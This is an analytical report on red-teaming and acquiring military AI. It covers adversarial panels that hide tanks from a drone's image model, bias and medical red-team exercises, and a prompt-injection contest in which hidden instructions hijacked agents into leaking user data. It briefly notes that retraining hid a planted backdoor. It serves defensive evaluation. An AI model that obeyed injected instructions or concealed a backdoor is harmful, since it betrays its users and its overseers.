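| Score against fixed attacks | On 1,000 withheld pictures, at the threshold used in flight, the model shall find at least 90% of vehicles with no attack. It shall find at least 70% when testers use whichever attack in suite version 3 works best on each picture. Each attack may change 5% of the picture and make 10,000 queries. The model shall raise no more than 50 false alarms in either test. |
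| Effort before failure | Four government specialists, each with experience of breaking image detectors, shall have the model's weights and 400 working hours in total. They shall not find a printable pattern that hides more than half of the vehicles in a withheld set of pictures. |
| Limit on mission loss | When the opposing force uses the panels, decoys and jamming in the agreed threat description, the crew shall correctly locate at least 70% of vehicles. It shall also locate at least 80% as many as in matched flights without an attack. |

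The score is the easiest to check and enforce, since the supplier and the buyer should get nearly the same result. But a supplier who knows the attacks can train the model to pass, even on withheld pictures. Keeping some attacks secret would help for a while. The suite of attacks also needs regular updates, and a supplier may fairly object to attacks added after it signed the contract.

A requirement based on certified radius would be harder to game, but the supplier could meet it without making the drone any better at finding a tank under a tarpaulin.

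The effort test comes closer to measuring what a commander wants to know, which is how hard an enemy would have to work. But its result depends heavily on the team and on luck. Suppose teams break a weak model after 200 hours on average, and success is equally likely in any hour. That model would survive a 400-hour test about 14% of the time, while a model that takes 800 hours on average would fail the same test about 39% of the time. Using several independent teams would give a better estimate, but qualified attackers are scarce.

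There is also no established procedure for making one team's 400 hours equivalent to another's. DARPA (2025) wrote that the Pentagon has defined phases for cyber red-teaming but none for AI security, and proposed similar phases for AI. How much a team can test in an hour also changes as tools improve. Nasr and colleagues had a language model suggest attacks and learn from the scores, which lets a small team try far more ideas. A clause should therefore specify the team's software and computing power as well as its hours, and the result should have an expiry date.

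Of the three, only the limit on mission loss covers the camera, the radio link and the crew together. It also lets the developer solve the problem outside the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current methods of making models robust are costly and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices may make them unnecessary. For the drone, that could mean adding a thermal camera or flying a second pass from another direction.

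The draft sets two limits because the performance of a drone that finds very little in normal conditions can't fall much under attack. Comparing the drone with its own normal performance also avoids a problem that the Department of Defense raises about requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which don't specify whether the standard is the best human or an average one.

Flight tests are expensive, and small ones give imprecise results. If the crew locates 15 of 20 vehicles with the system under attack, the score is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so the drone's true performance could be well above or well below the 70% limit. The result also applies only to the enemy that the opposing force portrayed. An unusually skilled crew can make up for a weak model, and the supplier can blame the crew if the drone fails.

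The three tests can give conflicting results. A drone with a fragile image model and a good thermal camera might fail the fixed suite but pass the flight test. The contract should specify which result decides, and for accepting the whole drone it should probably be the flight test, since that measures what the army is buying. The fixed suite could then screen the monthly updates. Any new model that scores clearly lower than the one used in the flight test would go back to the supplier or to the range for another test.

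## What do bug bounties and crowdsourced tests find?

Skilled attackers are scarce, so the Pentagon also invites outsiders to look for flaws. A *bug bounty* pays people for flaws they find and report under agreed rules. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* reports that the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon, launched the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. In its early years, more than 2,000 people reported over 400 different flaws in public websites and internal systems. One 17-year-old American submitted 30 in a 2017 Air Force contest, according to the same source.

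A bounty traditionally covers a limited set of systems for a short time. In November 2016 the Pentagon added a permanent *vulnerability disclosure programme*, which gives people a legal way to report a flaw at any time. According to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the programme's main expansion came in January 2021, when it grew from public websites to all publicly accessible systems.

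By April 2026, 5,749 researchers had taken part, and the running total was 59,698 "vulnerabilities", according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). That total apparently includes reports that were not actionable. The centre had processed 33,086 actionable reports, about 55% as many, including 107 in April. This is the closest published figure to a count of confirmed flaws.

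The most common type of flaw that month was information disclosure, where a system reveals something it should keep private. One researcher found an unsecured interface that gave out usernames and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators. An intruder could use a flaw like that as a first step towards reaching the computers that store the images used to train a drone. But the totals don't show whether the Pentagon's networks are becoming safer, because they also rise when more people search or when the rules let them search more systems.

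The future of the paid contests is less certain. In December 2023, CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023) announced a year-long bounty that began with the Defense Digital Service's public websites. The Pentagon has since dissolved that service and handed Hack the Pentagon to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. The centre's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says it has asked for money in the budget cycle for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027.

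### A fighter's data station and a satellite

In 2018 the Pentagon hired three security firms to extend its bug bounties to hardware, physical systems and other high-value equipment, according to FedTech's *DOD Expands ‘Hack the Pentagon’ to Include Hardware, Physical Systems* (2018). One person involved told eWeek that most details of this work are private, and that it includes simulating classified systems in unclassified settings.

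One test of aircraft equipment did become public. In August 2019, seven vetted hackers spent two days attacking a device that collects data from an F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors in flight. The Washington Post's *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019) reports that outside researchers had never before had physical access to the device. The hackers found flaws that could have shut it down. According to The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle*, these included bugs that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after the same group tested the system without physical access in November 2018.

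Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief weapons buyer, was surprised by how the hackers got in. RallyPoint's *How hackers breached an Air Force system* quotes him as saying that they used ports and functions nobody had cut off, which manufacturers didn't know were in their supply chain. The Air Force had told industry what to build but not what to remove. A contract for the drone's ground station could easily omit the same instruction.

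This was closer to a small commissioned red-team test than to an open bounty, since the hackers were few and carefully vetted. The Hack-A-Sat contest, which the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) sponsor, was more open. Five teams competed in its 2023 final, which had two challenges on the ground and seven on a satellite in orbit, according to ExecutiveGov's *US Military Holds 1st On-Orbit Hack-A-Sat Competition*. An Italian team won, Breaking Defense reports. The target was Moonlighter, a toaster-sized satellite built for hackers to attack. It had no propulsion, for safety, according to AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit*. The contest gave people practice on real space hardware, but it did not test a satellite that the armed forces depend on.

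### A bounty for biased answers

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, ran its first bounty on AI from 29 January to 27 February 2024. Participants looked for bias in an open-source chatbot's answers, either for or against legally protected groups. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports a prize fund of $24,000. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the entries against a rubric.

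The winner described the contest in SecuringDev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, and the top three shared most of the prize money. Participants gave the chatbot imaginary military tasks, such as choosing people for officer training. The winner submitted 150 findings. The chatbot discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that senior officers were men, and favoured bids from companies whose chief executives were men with English names.

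Scoring caused many arguments. The organisers had no established way to classify findings and no clear test for whether an answer was biased. They rejected some findings because the chatbot had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely". They threw out several others after the winner asked them to correct the priority, and changed some rules before the second round. This account comes from only one participant, though that participant won.

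One of the winner's tests shows why scoring was difficult. The chatbot chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. The winner presents this as evidence of bias because it would almost never happen by chance, but a fair system that always chose the three best-qualified people would do the same. A better test is to change only a candidate's name or sex and check whether the choice changes. The winner later moved towards this method, holding most factors constant and varying one or more.

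Participants in this contest looked for bias that would mainly harm the Pentagon's own staff and suppliers. None of them played an enemy, and a chatbot without that bias could still follow an instruction hidden in a captured document.

### Two hundred participants and three chatbots

In CDAO's next exercise, in autumn 2024, the testers were potential users of the product. More than 200 volunteers from the military health system took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the exercise.

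Participants compared three popular language models on two realistic tasks involving fictional patients, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias, and that the Pentagon declined to reveal them afterwards.

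The exercise produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. The public accounts don't include the organisers' scoring method, the number of prompts participants tried, or separate results for the three models.

The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, according to the announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. It also expected the findings to influence its policies on generative AI. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CDAO was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Eight months later, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) still listed crowdsourcing as one of the office's three approaches to checking AI. The slides also mention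 red-teaming the most advanced models but contain no results.

### Why 800 findings can't pick a winner

A buyer can't choose between the three models from a total, or even from a total for each model. Suppose the 800 findings were divided like this:

| Model | Findings | Attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Serious findings | Serious findings per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
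| A | 300 | 6,000 | 50 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 260 | 2,600 | 100 | 13 | 5 |
| C | 240 | 8,000 | 30 | 80 | 10 |

Model C makes serious errors, such as leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary, ten times as often as model A, even though it has the fewest findings and the lowest rate of findings overall. Most of A's faults might be clumsy phrases that a doctor would ignore. A buyer needs both the number of attempts and a severity scale to compare how often the models make serious errors.

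Duplicates can also distort the count, since 50 people may report the same fault. A hospital deciding whether to use any of the models also needs to know how often its staff make similar mistakes now, such as when tired doctors leave things out of notes.

Chang and colleagues published more from a civilian exercise. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* includes their prompts and reviewers' notes on the answers, so other researchers can check the judgements or give the same prompts to a newer model. According to the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, they found that 20.1% of the answers were inappropriate, and just over half of those, or about one in ten of all answers, contained made-up information.

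Participants wrote the prompts to cause trouble, so even that rate doesn't measure how often a doctor would see bad answers at work. It is more useful for comparing models given identical prompts. The Pentagon could use its planned datasets for such comparisons, as long as vendors don't see them.

### A contest to hijack AI agents

The agent-hijacking contest described earlier did record the total number of attempts, more than 250,000 against 13 models, so a success rate can be calculated. CAISI, part of NIST, analysed the data with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and the contest's host, Gray Swan. Participants tried prompt injection on agents that were using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. A successful attack might make the agent send out its user's private data.

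Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so the finding that every model failed at least once is less informative than it sounds. A model would count as hijacked whether it failed once in 19,000 attempts or once in ten. For a buyer, the difference in failure rates roughly indicates how long an enemy would have to search for wording that works. Once the enemy finds such wording, though, it can put the same text in every document it leaves behind.

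More capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack, so an army can't assume they are safer. Some families of attack also worked across many models and tasks, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

That makes it less reliable to check one company's model with another's. Suppose headquarters has a second company's model check the first model's summary of captured documents, and hidden instructions fool each model 10% of the time. Both models would be fooled only 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if the instructions that fooled one always fooled the other.

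The contestants specialised in attacking models, while the volunteers in the medical exercise could recognise a dangerous summary. An army that wants an agent to handle medical records would need both groups, because a hijacked agent might change a dose in a way that only a clinician would notice.

### Who attacks a chatbot before the military uses it?

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, is meant for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

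Impact levels concern the security of the cloud service that stores and processes the data. A service could keep every intruder out and still run a chatbot that follows instructions hidden in an uploaded file. This is a realistic risk for ChatGPT Mil, the military version, because it lets users work with files.

Public accounts of the launch don't show whether anyone ran adversarial tests on these versions of the models before people began using them. The companies or the government may have done so privately. Three groups could do this testing, and the public evidence about each is uneven.

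**The vendor** has the model first but, like the drone's developer, wants to make the sale. A test of its public chatbot may not cover the military version, which has different settings and uses different documents. The Federation of American Scientists describes the Pentagon's current benchmarking as a set of vendor-led pilot programmes and wants CDAO to replace them with a formal initiative.

A government evaluator such as CAISI is more independent. CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones and found the DeepSeek models easier to trick into sending fraudulent emails, running malicious software and giving away login details. Such comparisons help a buyer reject a weak model, but they don't show how a model will behave when it handles military orders or intelligence reports.

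The users know those tasks. The medical pilot is the clearest public case of military staff testing commercial language models before adopting them, but the Pentagon has not named the three models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is now on GenAI.mil. Newer versions have probably replaced all three.

Repeating the pilot for every new model would be difficult because the Pentagon wants models in service within 30 days of release. A small standing panel of users would be more practical. It could run the saved prompts on the first day and spend the rest of the month writing new ones.

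Crowdsourced testing is harder still on classified networks, because people without security clearances can't attack a model there. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of CDAO said the department planned to offer more models at all classification levels. Uncleared testers could attack an unclassified copy loaded with invented documents, much as bounty contractors already simulate other classified systems. That would test the model but miss any weakness in the secret databases and tools connected to it. Results from tests on the real networks would probably be classified too.

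### What a crowd can and can't reach

Crowds are good at finding faults that many people might find. If each of 200 people has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular fault, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99^200). Ten specialists with a 10% chance each would find it only about 65% of the time. But if finding the fault takes equipment or access that nobody in the crowd has, adding people makes no difference.

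This makes a crowd a good choice for testing the language model that summarises the drone's detections at headquarters. Intelligence analysts could feed it false reports, contradictory sightings and documents with hidden instructions. They would notice if a summary left out the most important report, whereas a machine-learning engineer might miss the omission because the summary read well.

Crowdsourced testing suits the image model less well. CDAO could put a copy online and invite people to upload altered pictures of tanks, but the results would poorly predict how the model handles printed patterns seen from the air. The crowd also couldn't test a pattern together with jamming, or against the drone's real crew.

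An open contest would also let foreign intelligence services practise attacking the model. They could submit a few weak attacks, watch what the organisers accepted, and keep the best attack for a war. A $24,000 prize fund wouldn't persuade a state to disclose that attack. The organisers could admit only vetted people, as the Air Force did with the F-15, but that test had seven hackers, too few to provide the breadth that makes a crowd useful.

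## What happens to a weakness once it is found?

Suppose the panels work. In the drone's flight test, the crew misses the tank on 10 of the first 12 valid pairs of passes with one panel design, and the testers stop there, as planned. They can report the result, but they can't order anyone to fix the drone.

| Decision | Who makes it | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the weakness? | The test team | High, because the crew misses most tanks that carry the panel |
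| Should the programme fix it, and how? | The programme manager | Retrain the model or add a thermal camera |
| Did the fix work? | The testers | Fly against the old panel and some new ones |
| May the system operate with its security risks? | The authorising official | Connect the ground station to the Army's network, or keep it separate |
| Should the military produce or field it? | The acquisition official responsible for the milestone | Buy 1,000 drones, a few, or none |
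| How should troops use it? | The commander | Never treat an empty screen as proof that a valley is clear |

The Department of Defense requires test plans to describe how the team will record and track vulnerabilities and judge their severity. This makes it harder for a programme to redefine "serious" after seeing the results. Cyber findings also go into a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists each unfixed weakness with a remedy and a deadline. The department's survivability manual requires this list only for cyber testing. Testers still have to track the panel weakness, but a programme could call it a performance shortfall and leave it off the list.

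The programme manager must set aside resources and time for repairs and retesting. The manual also tells the test team to advise on contract terms, including the contractor's responsibility for repairs. If the drone's contract doesn't cover repairs, the contractor may treat them as new work and charge for them.

### Permission to operate and permission to buy

An authorising official considers whether a system would endanger the data and networks it uses. An acquisition official considers whether the system is worth buying, which also depends on its price, its performance and how badly troops need it. The two can disagree, so an army might buy drones that it isn't yet allowed to connect to its network, or turn down a secure drone because it can't find tanks.

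The security decision may never arise for a small drone. ExecutiveGov reports that, under Army rules from February 2026, drones of 55 pounds or less need both an authorisation to operate and an authority to connect before they can join the department's network. Drones that do not connect to Army networks are exempt from formal authorisation. The exemption is reasonable for network security, but the panels fool a standalone drone just as easily as a connected one. For an exempt drone, only the acquisition official and the commander would have to weigh that weakness.

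The U.S. Army (2025) bars authorising officials from accepting risk beyond the firewall of the network they control, because a weak system can give an intruder a way into neighbouring systems. The officials can't delegate the decision to accept risk, but their representatives handle the daily work and advise them on risk.

An official who isn't ready to approve a system can issue an *interim authorisation to test*, which allows testing only. The U.S. Army (2024) acknowledged that unclear procedures had delayed these authorisations. Officials can also refuse approval outright. The U.S. Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025) provides for this when financial systems fail cyber inspections.

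*Army Expands Cyber Command Authority to Corps Level in New Pilot* (Smith, 2025) describes a trial that moves some authority closer to the fighting by letting corps commanders manage their own "cyber terrain". A corps commander probably understands the mission better than an official at headquarters does, but may know less about the danger to other units' networks.

### Waiving a rule and accepting a risk

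A waiver lifts a requirement, while risk acceptance is a decision to proceed despite a known weakness. If officials waive a test, as the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board may be able to do, they may never learn what risk they are taking.

In September 2025, the Army National Guard received a waiver from the normal authorisation process for local networks that carry secret information. The U.S. Army (2025) granted the waiver because a replacement was due by March 2026, before staff could finish the paperwork for each network. Authorising each network separately would also have cost another $1.5 million. The Guard had to keep the risk at a level the Army's chief information officer found acceptable, and a cybersecurity provider had to monitor the networks.

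That waiver at least had a reason, a price and a likely end date. The date was its weak point, because the old networks would keep running without the usual assessment if their replacement was late. For other exceptions, the U.S. Army's *Army System Authorization and Access Request Policy* (2025) requires a written justification covering cost and the effect on the mission.

### What auditors found

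Testers sometimes find the same weaknesses when they test a system again. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a programme that had fixed only a small part of what an earlier assessment found. According to IEEE-USA InSight, programme officials who spoke to GAO believed that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. That objection is sometimes fair, because a red team may start with a password that an outsider wouldn't have, though a spy or a careless contractor could give an enemy the same password.

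In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general published a follow-up audit of how the department had responded to red-team findings. The auditors recommended that the head of Southern Command, which directs American forces in Latin America, rank every unfixed vulnerability from red-team reports by risk, act immediately on the worst, and add any that couldn't be fixed right away to an approved plan of action. The recommendation implies that the command hadn't been doing this consistently.

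The federal inspectors general's website lists that recommendation as open, along with three others that ask the department to work out how many red teams it needs and to set baselines for their training and tools. An open recommendation doesn't prove that the original weaknesses remain, because a command may have fixed them without yet satisfying the auditors.

Department-wide totals cover cybersecurity audits of every kind, so they don't show what share of red-team findings the department has fixed. The department had 330 open cybersecurity recommendations in September 2019, according to DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*. By August 2020 DoD OIG counted 459, or 39% more, with the oldest dating from 2011. Auditors had issued 44 more reports in the year to June 2020, so part of the increase probably came from new recommendations. In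 January 2023, DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding DoD Cybersecurity* again urged managers to act promptly on open recommendations.

The Army has been moving money from finding weaknesses to fixing them. It requested $6.4 million for one programme of cyber assessments in fiscal year 2026, down from the $10.1 million Congress provided for 2025, and dropped the funding for an acquisition red team, according to HigherGov. The Army wants to concentrate on vulnerabilities that assessments and intelligence have already revealed. If it has more findings than it can fix, another red team will mostly add to the backlog. But a new weapon with an AI model has few known weaknesses to fix, so the cut could do it more harm than good.

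Systems can also stay in service for years while testers keep reporting problems. Fortune (2016) reported that in 2015 the operational test office said a newer version of WIN-T, the Army's battlefield network, had improved but still had cyber vulnerabilities. The office warned of a risk to the wider defence network because so many systems were interconnected. Eleven combat brigades already had the network, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. An Army spokesman called the improvements "an ongoing effort", a description that set no deadline.

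### The memo on the Army's new command network

The Army is replacing WIN-T with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a combination of radios, computers, shared data and applications, some of which use AI. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

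Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws that reviewers still had to assess.

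Chiulli blamed the process as well as the software. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes the memo as describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The published extracts don't mention a red team or an attack on an AI model. Most of the problems were basic, and a security review can find them without attacking the system.

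Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This could be true, since the published counts of code flaws concern third-party applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had quickly helped the developer sort through the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

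dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports that, according to Army officials, these measures let an exercise go ahead on 15 September without delay. Ten days is enough time to restrict accounts and switch on logging, but short for assessing more than 600 possible flaws. On 3 October Garciga told Stone that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army doesn't appear to have published an independent retest, so the public evidence that the problems are fixed comes from the people responsible for fixing them.

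The Army has since tightened its checks. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during its tests and passed the findings to developers. In one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. A year earlier, Chiulli had complained that the Army couldn't see what was happening on the platform.

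In a May 2026 exercise, a division also used the system during cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats, according to U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The announcement doesn't report how the system performed. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that after an earlier exercise, in January and February, Army evaluators said later tests would still need to review the system's vulnerabilities and examine how it would survive new threats.

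Test results have also changed the programme's requirements. After a test event in 2024, the Army refined the requirements for all four layers of NGC2 in its main statement of what the system must do. GAO doesn't say whether an attack prompted any of these changes. An adversarial finding could also change requirements, because the survivability manual tells testers to identify weak or missing requirements and programme managers to use the results in contracts.

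In July 2026 the Army decided to give parts of the system to more units, after a ten-day desert exercise with about 10,000 soldiers. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and connections dropped fairly often. III Armored Corps began receiving the computing and communications layers in September, and I Corps was due to start on the full system in October, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026).

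The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule for doing so. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports contracts worth $93.6 million for new applications, all of which will need the checks that some earlier ones missed.

### Why an AI finding is hard to close

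Some of the faults in Chiulli's memo, such as a log that doesn't record what a user did, are easy to check after a repair. It is much harder to decide when the drone's developer has fixed the panel problem.

Suppose the developer retrains the model on pictures of the successful panel, and the crew then misses the tank on 3 of 30 passes, down from 10 of 12. With so few passes, the true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The retrained model may also miss netted tanks that the old model used to find.

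Later updates can also reopen a fixed weakness. If each monthly update had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be 46% (1 − 0.95^12). Testers should therefore keep every successful attack and run it against each new version.

The wording of a finding also affects what the programme must do to close it. If the testers write "panel design 2 hides tanks", the programme can close the finding once the model recognises that panel, even though an enemy would print a different one. If they write "printed panels can hide tanks", closing it should require a fresh team, with an agreed amount of time and access, to try new designs and fail. Many of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have passed the easier retest. In some experiments on language models, retraining even hid a planted backdoor without removing it.

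The vendor of a commercial language model may own the weights and be the only party able to retrain the model. The military can filter the model's inputs, limit what it may do, or stop using it, but has to ask the vendor for a deeper repair. The vendor may have millions of other customers who would dislike the change. It may also deliver the repair in a new version with many other differences, and testers would have to examine that version from the beginning. The June 2026 presidential memorandum requires government approval for such changes, and waiting for that approval could delay an urgent fix.

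The Army is close to introducing *continuous authorisation* for applications, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Under this approach, officials approve a developer's process and monitoring instead of reviewing each release, which should speed up security patches. For the drone's model, though, quick approval would be useful only if the automatic checks included attacks on the model as well as scans of its code.

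Sometimes the better repair is outside the model, such as adding the thermal camera. The programme could then record the panel weakness as contained rather than fixed, and note that the protection depends on the thermal camera working.

### When is it reasonable to field the weakness?

A flawed system can be much better than none. Suppose a unit's scouts find 50 of 200 enemy vehicles without the drone. With it, the unit finds 180 if the enemy has no panels and 60 if every vehicle carries them. The drone helps in both cases, and the unit would go without that help if it waited six months for a better model. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues, as Hegseth does, that moving too slowly is the bigger danger.

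But the calculation assumes that the commander keeps sending out scouts and knows that the drone's picture may be incomplete. If the enemy uses panels, 140 vehicles are missing from the map. A commander who believes the map and sends a convoy down an apparently empty road could lose more than one who had no drone and expected an ambush.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) argues that the current authorisation process keeps good commercial technology from the troops. It proposes favouring rapid fielding, with published critical controls and continuous AI red-teaming. Approval from any one authorising official would allow immediate use across a service. A "no list" would exclude the most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command and control, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines. But Carroll rejects an earlier proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to drop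 pre-authorisation compliance checks, because a fine can't undo the damage if an unassessed system leaks sensitive data.

Sharing approvals would save a lot of repeated work on ordinary software, but it is riskier when the importance of a weakness depends on the mission. An official might reasonably accept the panel problem for a unit with plenty of scouts, and a second unit with no scouts could then receive the same drone because of that approval. The conditions of an approval, including any limits on use, should therefore be shared with it.

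To make an informed decision about the drone, an official would first need the test result in terms a commander can use, namely that the crew missed 10 of 12 tanks carrying one panel design. The official would also need to know how much time and access the testers needed, since a panel designed in an afternoon is more worrying than one that took six weeks and required the model's weights. The record should name the person accepting the risk and explain why waiting would be worse. It should also set a date for a new decision and require an earlier one if the developer changes the model or the enemy starts using panels.

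Someone also has to look for signs that the enemy has found the weakness. The tanks the drone misses won't appear in its reports, so the unit would have to compare the drone's detections with scouts' reports and with the wrecks the unit finds after a battle. If other units choose their routes from the drone's map, their commanders should also have a say in the decision, because their troops would be driving those routes.

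## Who is told about the weaknesses?

Every unit that flies the drone would benefit from knowing that one crew missed 10 of 12 tanks carrying a particular panel. An enemy would benefit even more, because it could print that panel instead of testing hundreds of its own. The Pentagon therefore usually classifies the details of a weapon's weaknesses.

A test report can also reveal what American intelligence knows. Testers build jammers and decoys to resemble the enemy's, so even a report that a drone resisted a certain type of jammer would show the enemy that the United States has studied that type.

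Programmes follow a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a system that staff must keep secret. These guides can become outdated as the equipment changes. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E told the Army to update the guide for its body armour to include the newer generation. An old guide for the drone might cover the camera's range but leave staff unsure whether to classify the model's error rate or the image file for a successful panel.

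### Who needs to know what?

| Reader | What they need to know about the panels | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Everything, including the design | Very little |
| Drone crews | An empty screen doesn't mean an empty valley | Many soldiers lack the clearance to learn why |
| Supplier | The design, and the pictures in which it worked | Engineers may lack clearances |
| Congress | How many tanks the crew misses, and when a fix is due | Members may have to ask for the classified report |
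| Allies with the same drone | Whether their version has the weakness | The United States must agree to share the finding |
| Public | Whether testers tried such attacks, and whether a serious weakness remains | Most of the answer may be secret |

Crews need a warning more than the details. The Army could tell them to check every empty screen against a scout's report, without mentioning panels. But soldiers who don't know the reason for an instruction are more likely to ignore it when in a hurry.

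Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the military services to report operational test results promptly to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director must pass safety concerns about major programmes to their managers and answer Congress's requests for information. The section does not require anyone to tell troops, suppliers or allies, so what they learn depends on policy, contracts and agreements between governments.

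### A helicopter's missing cyber results

The public may learn little about a cyber test, as with the test of the MH-139A Grey Wolf, a helicopter that will carry security forces at American nuclear missile bases. According to DOT&E, the Air Force tested the helicopter from January to June 2025, with two rounds each of cooperative and adversarial cyber testing.

The public entry in the 2025 report lists problems with the intercom and gun mount, long repairs caused by scarce parts, and engine restrictions that kept crews from hovering or landing in dusty conditions. On cyber attack, the office disclosed only that the tests took place and were adequate. It reserved the results for a classified report planned for early 2026, with a classified annex on survivability to follow after electromagnetic pulse tests. Readers of the public entry therefore cannot tell whether the red team failed completely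 or took over the helicopter's systems.

Entries for the Army's Precision Strike Missile and the new GPS control system also leave the cyber assessment to classified reports. The entry for the Small Diameter Bomb II, a guided bomb, is more informative. It states that cyber testing in fiscal year 2019 was inadequate, partly because the bomb tested didn't represent the production version, and that the Pentagon still hadn't corrected the shortfalls. The office can evidently criticise a test in public without describing a weakness an enemy could use.

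### Twenty-five years of reports

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to its annual reports from its public website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the missing links went back 25 years. The Pentagon told reporters it had moved the reports to a secure site that requires an official identity card.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable worry. One public document might reveal that the drone has only a daylight camera, and another that money for a thermal camera arrives in 2028. Neither fact is alarming alone, but an enemy with both could work out how long its panels have to fool only one kind of sensor. AI makes it easy to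 search thousands of pages for such combinations.

But removing the links did little to prevent this. The files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, and POGO has published an archive. Any capable intelligence service had probably downloaded the old reports years ago. The argument is stronger for future reports, but an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't clarify whether the public would be able to read them.

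Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They accepted that some findings must stay classified, but argued that public reports help ensure the military fixes critical faults before they hurt anyone. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by 26 August.

In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that Congress will have less information for deciding how to buy weapons. Congress still receives the annual report by law, so the loss falls more directly on journalists and outside experts, who often point out what busy members have missed. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already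 become too bland to separate good weapons from bad ones.

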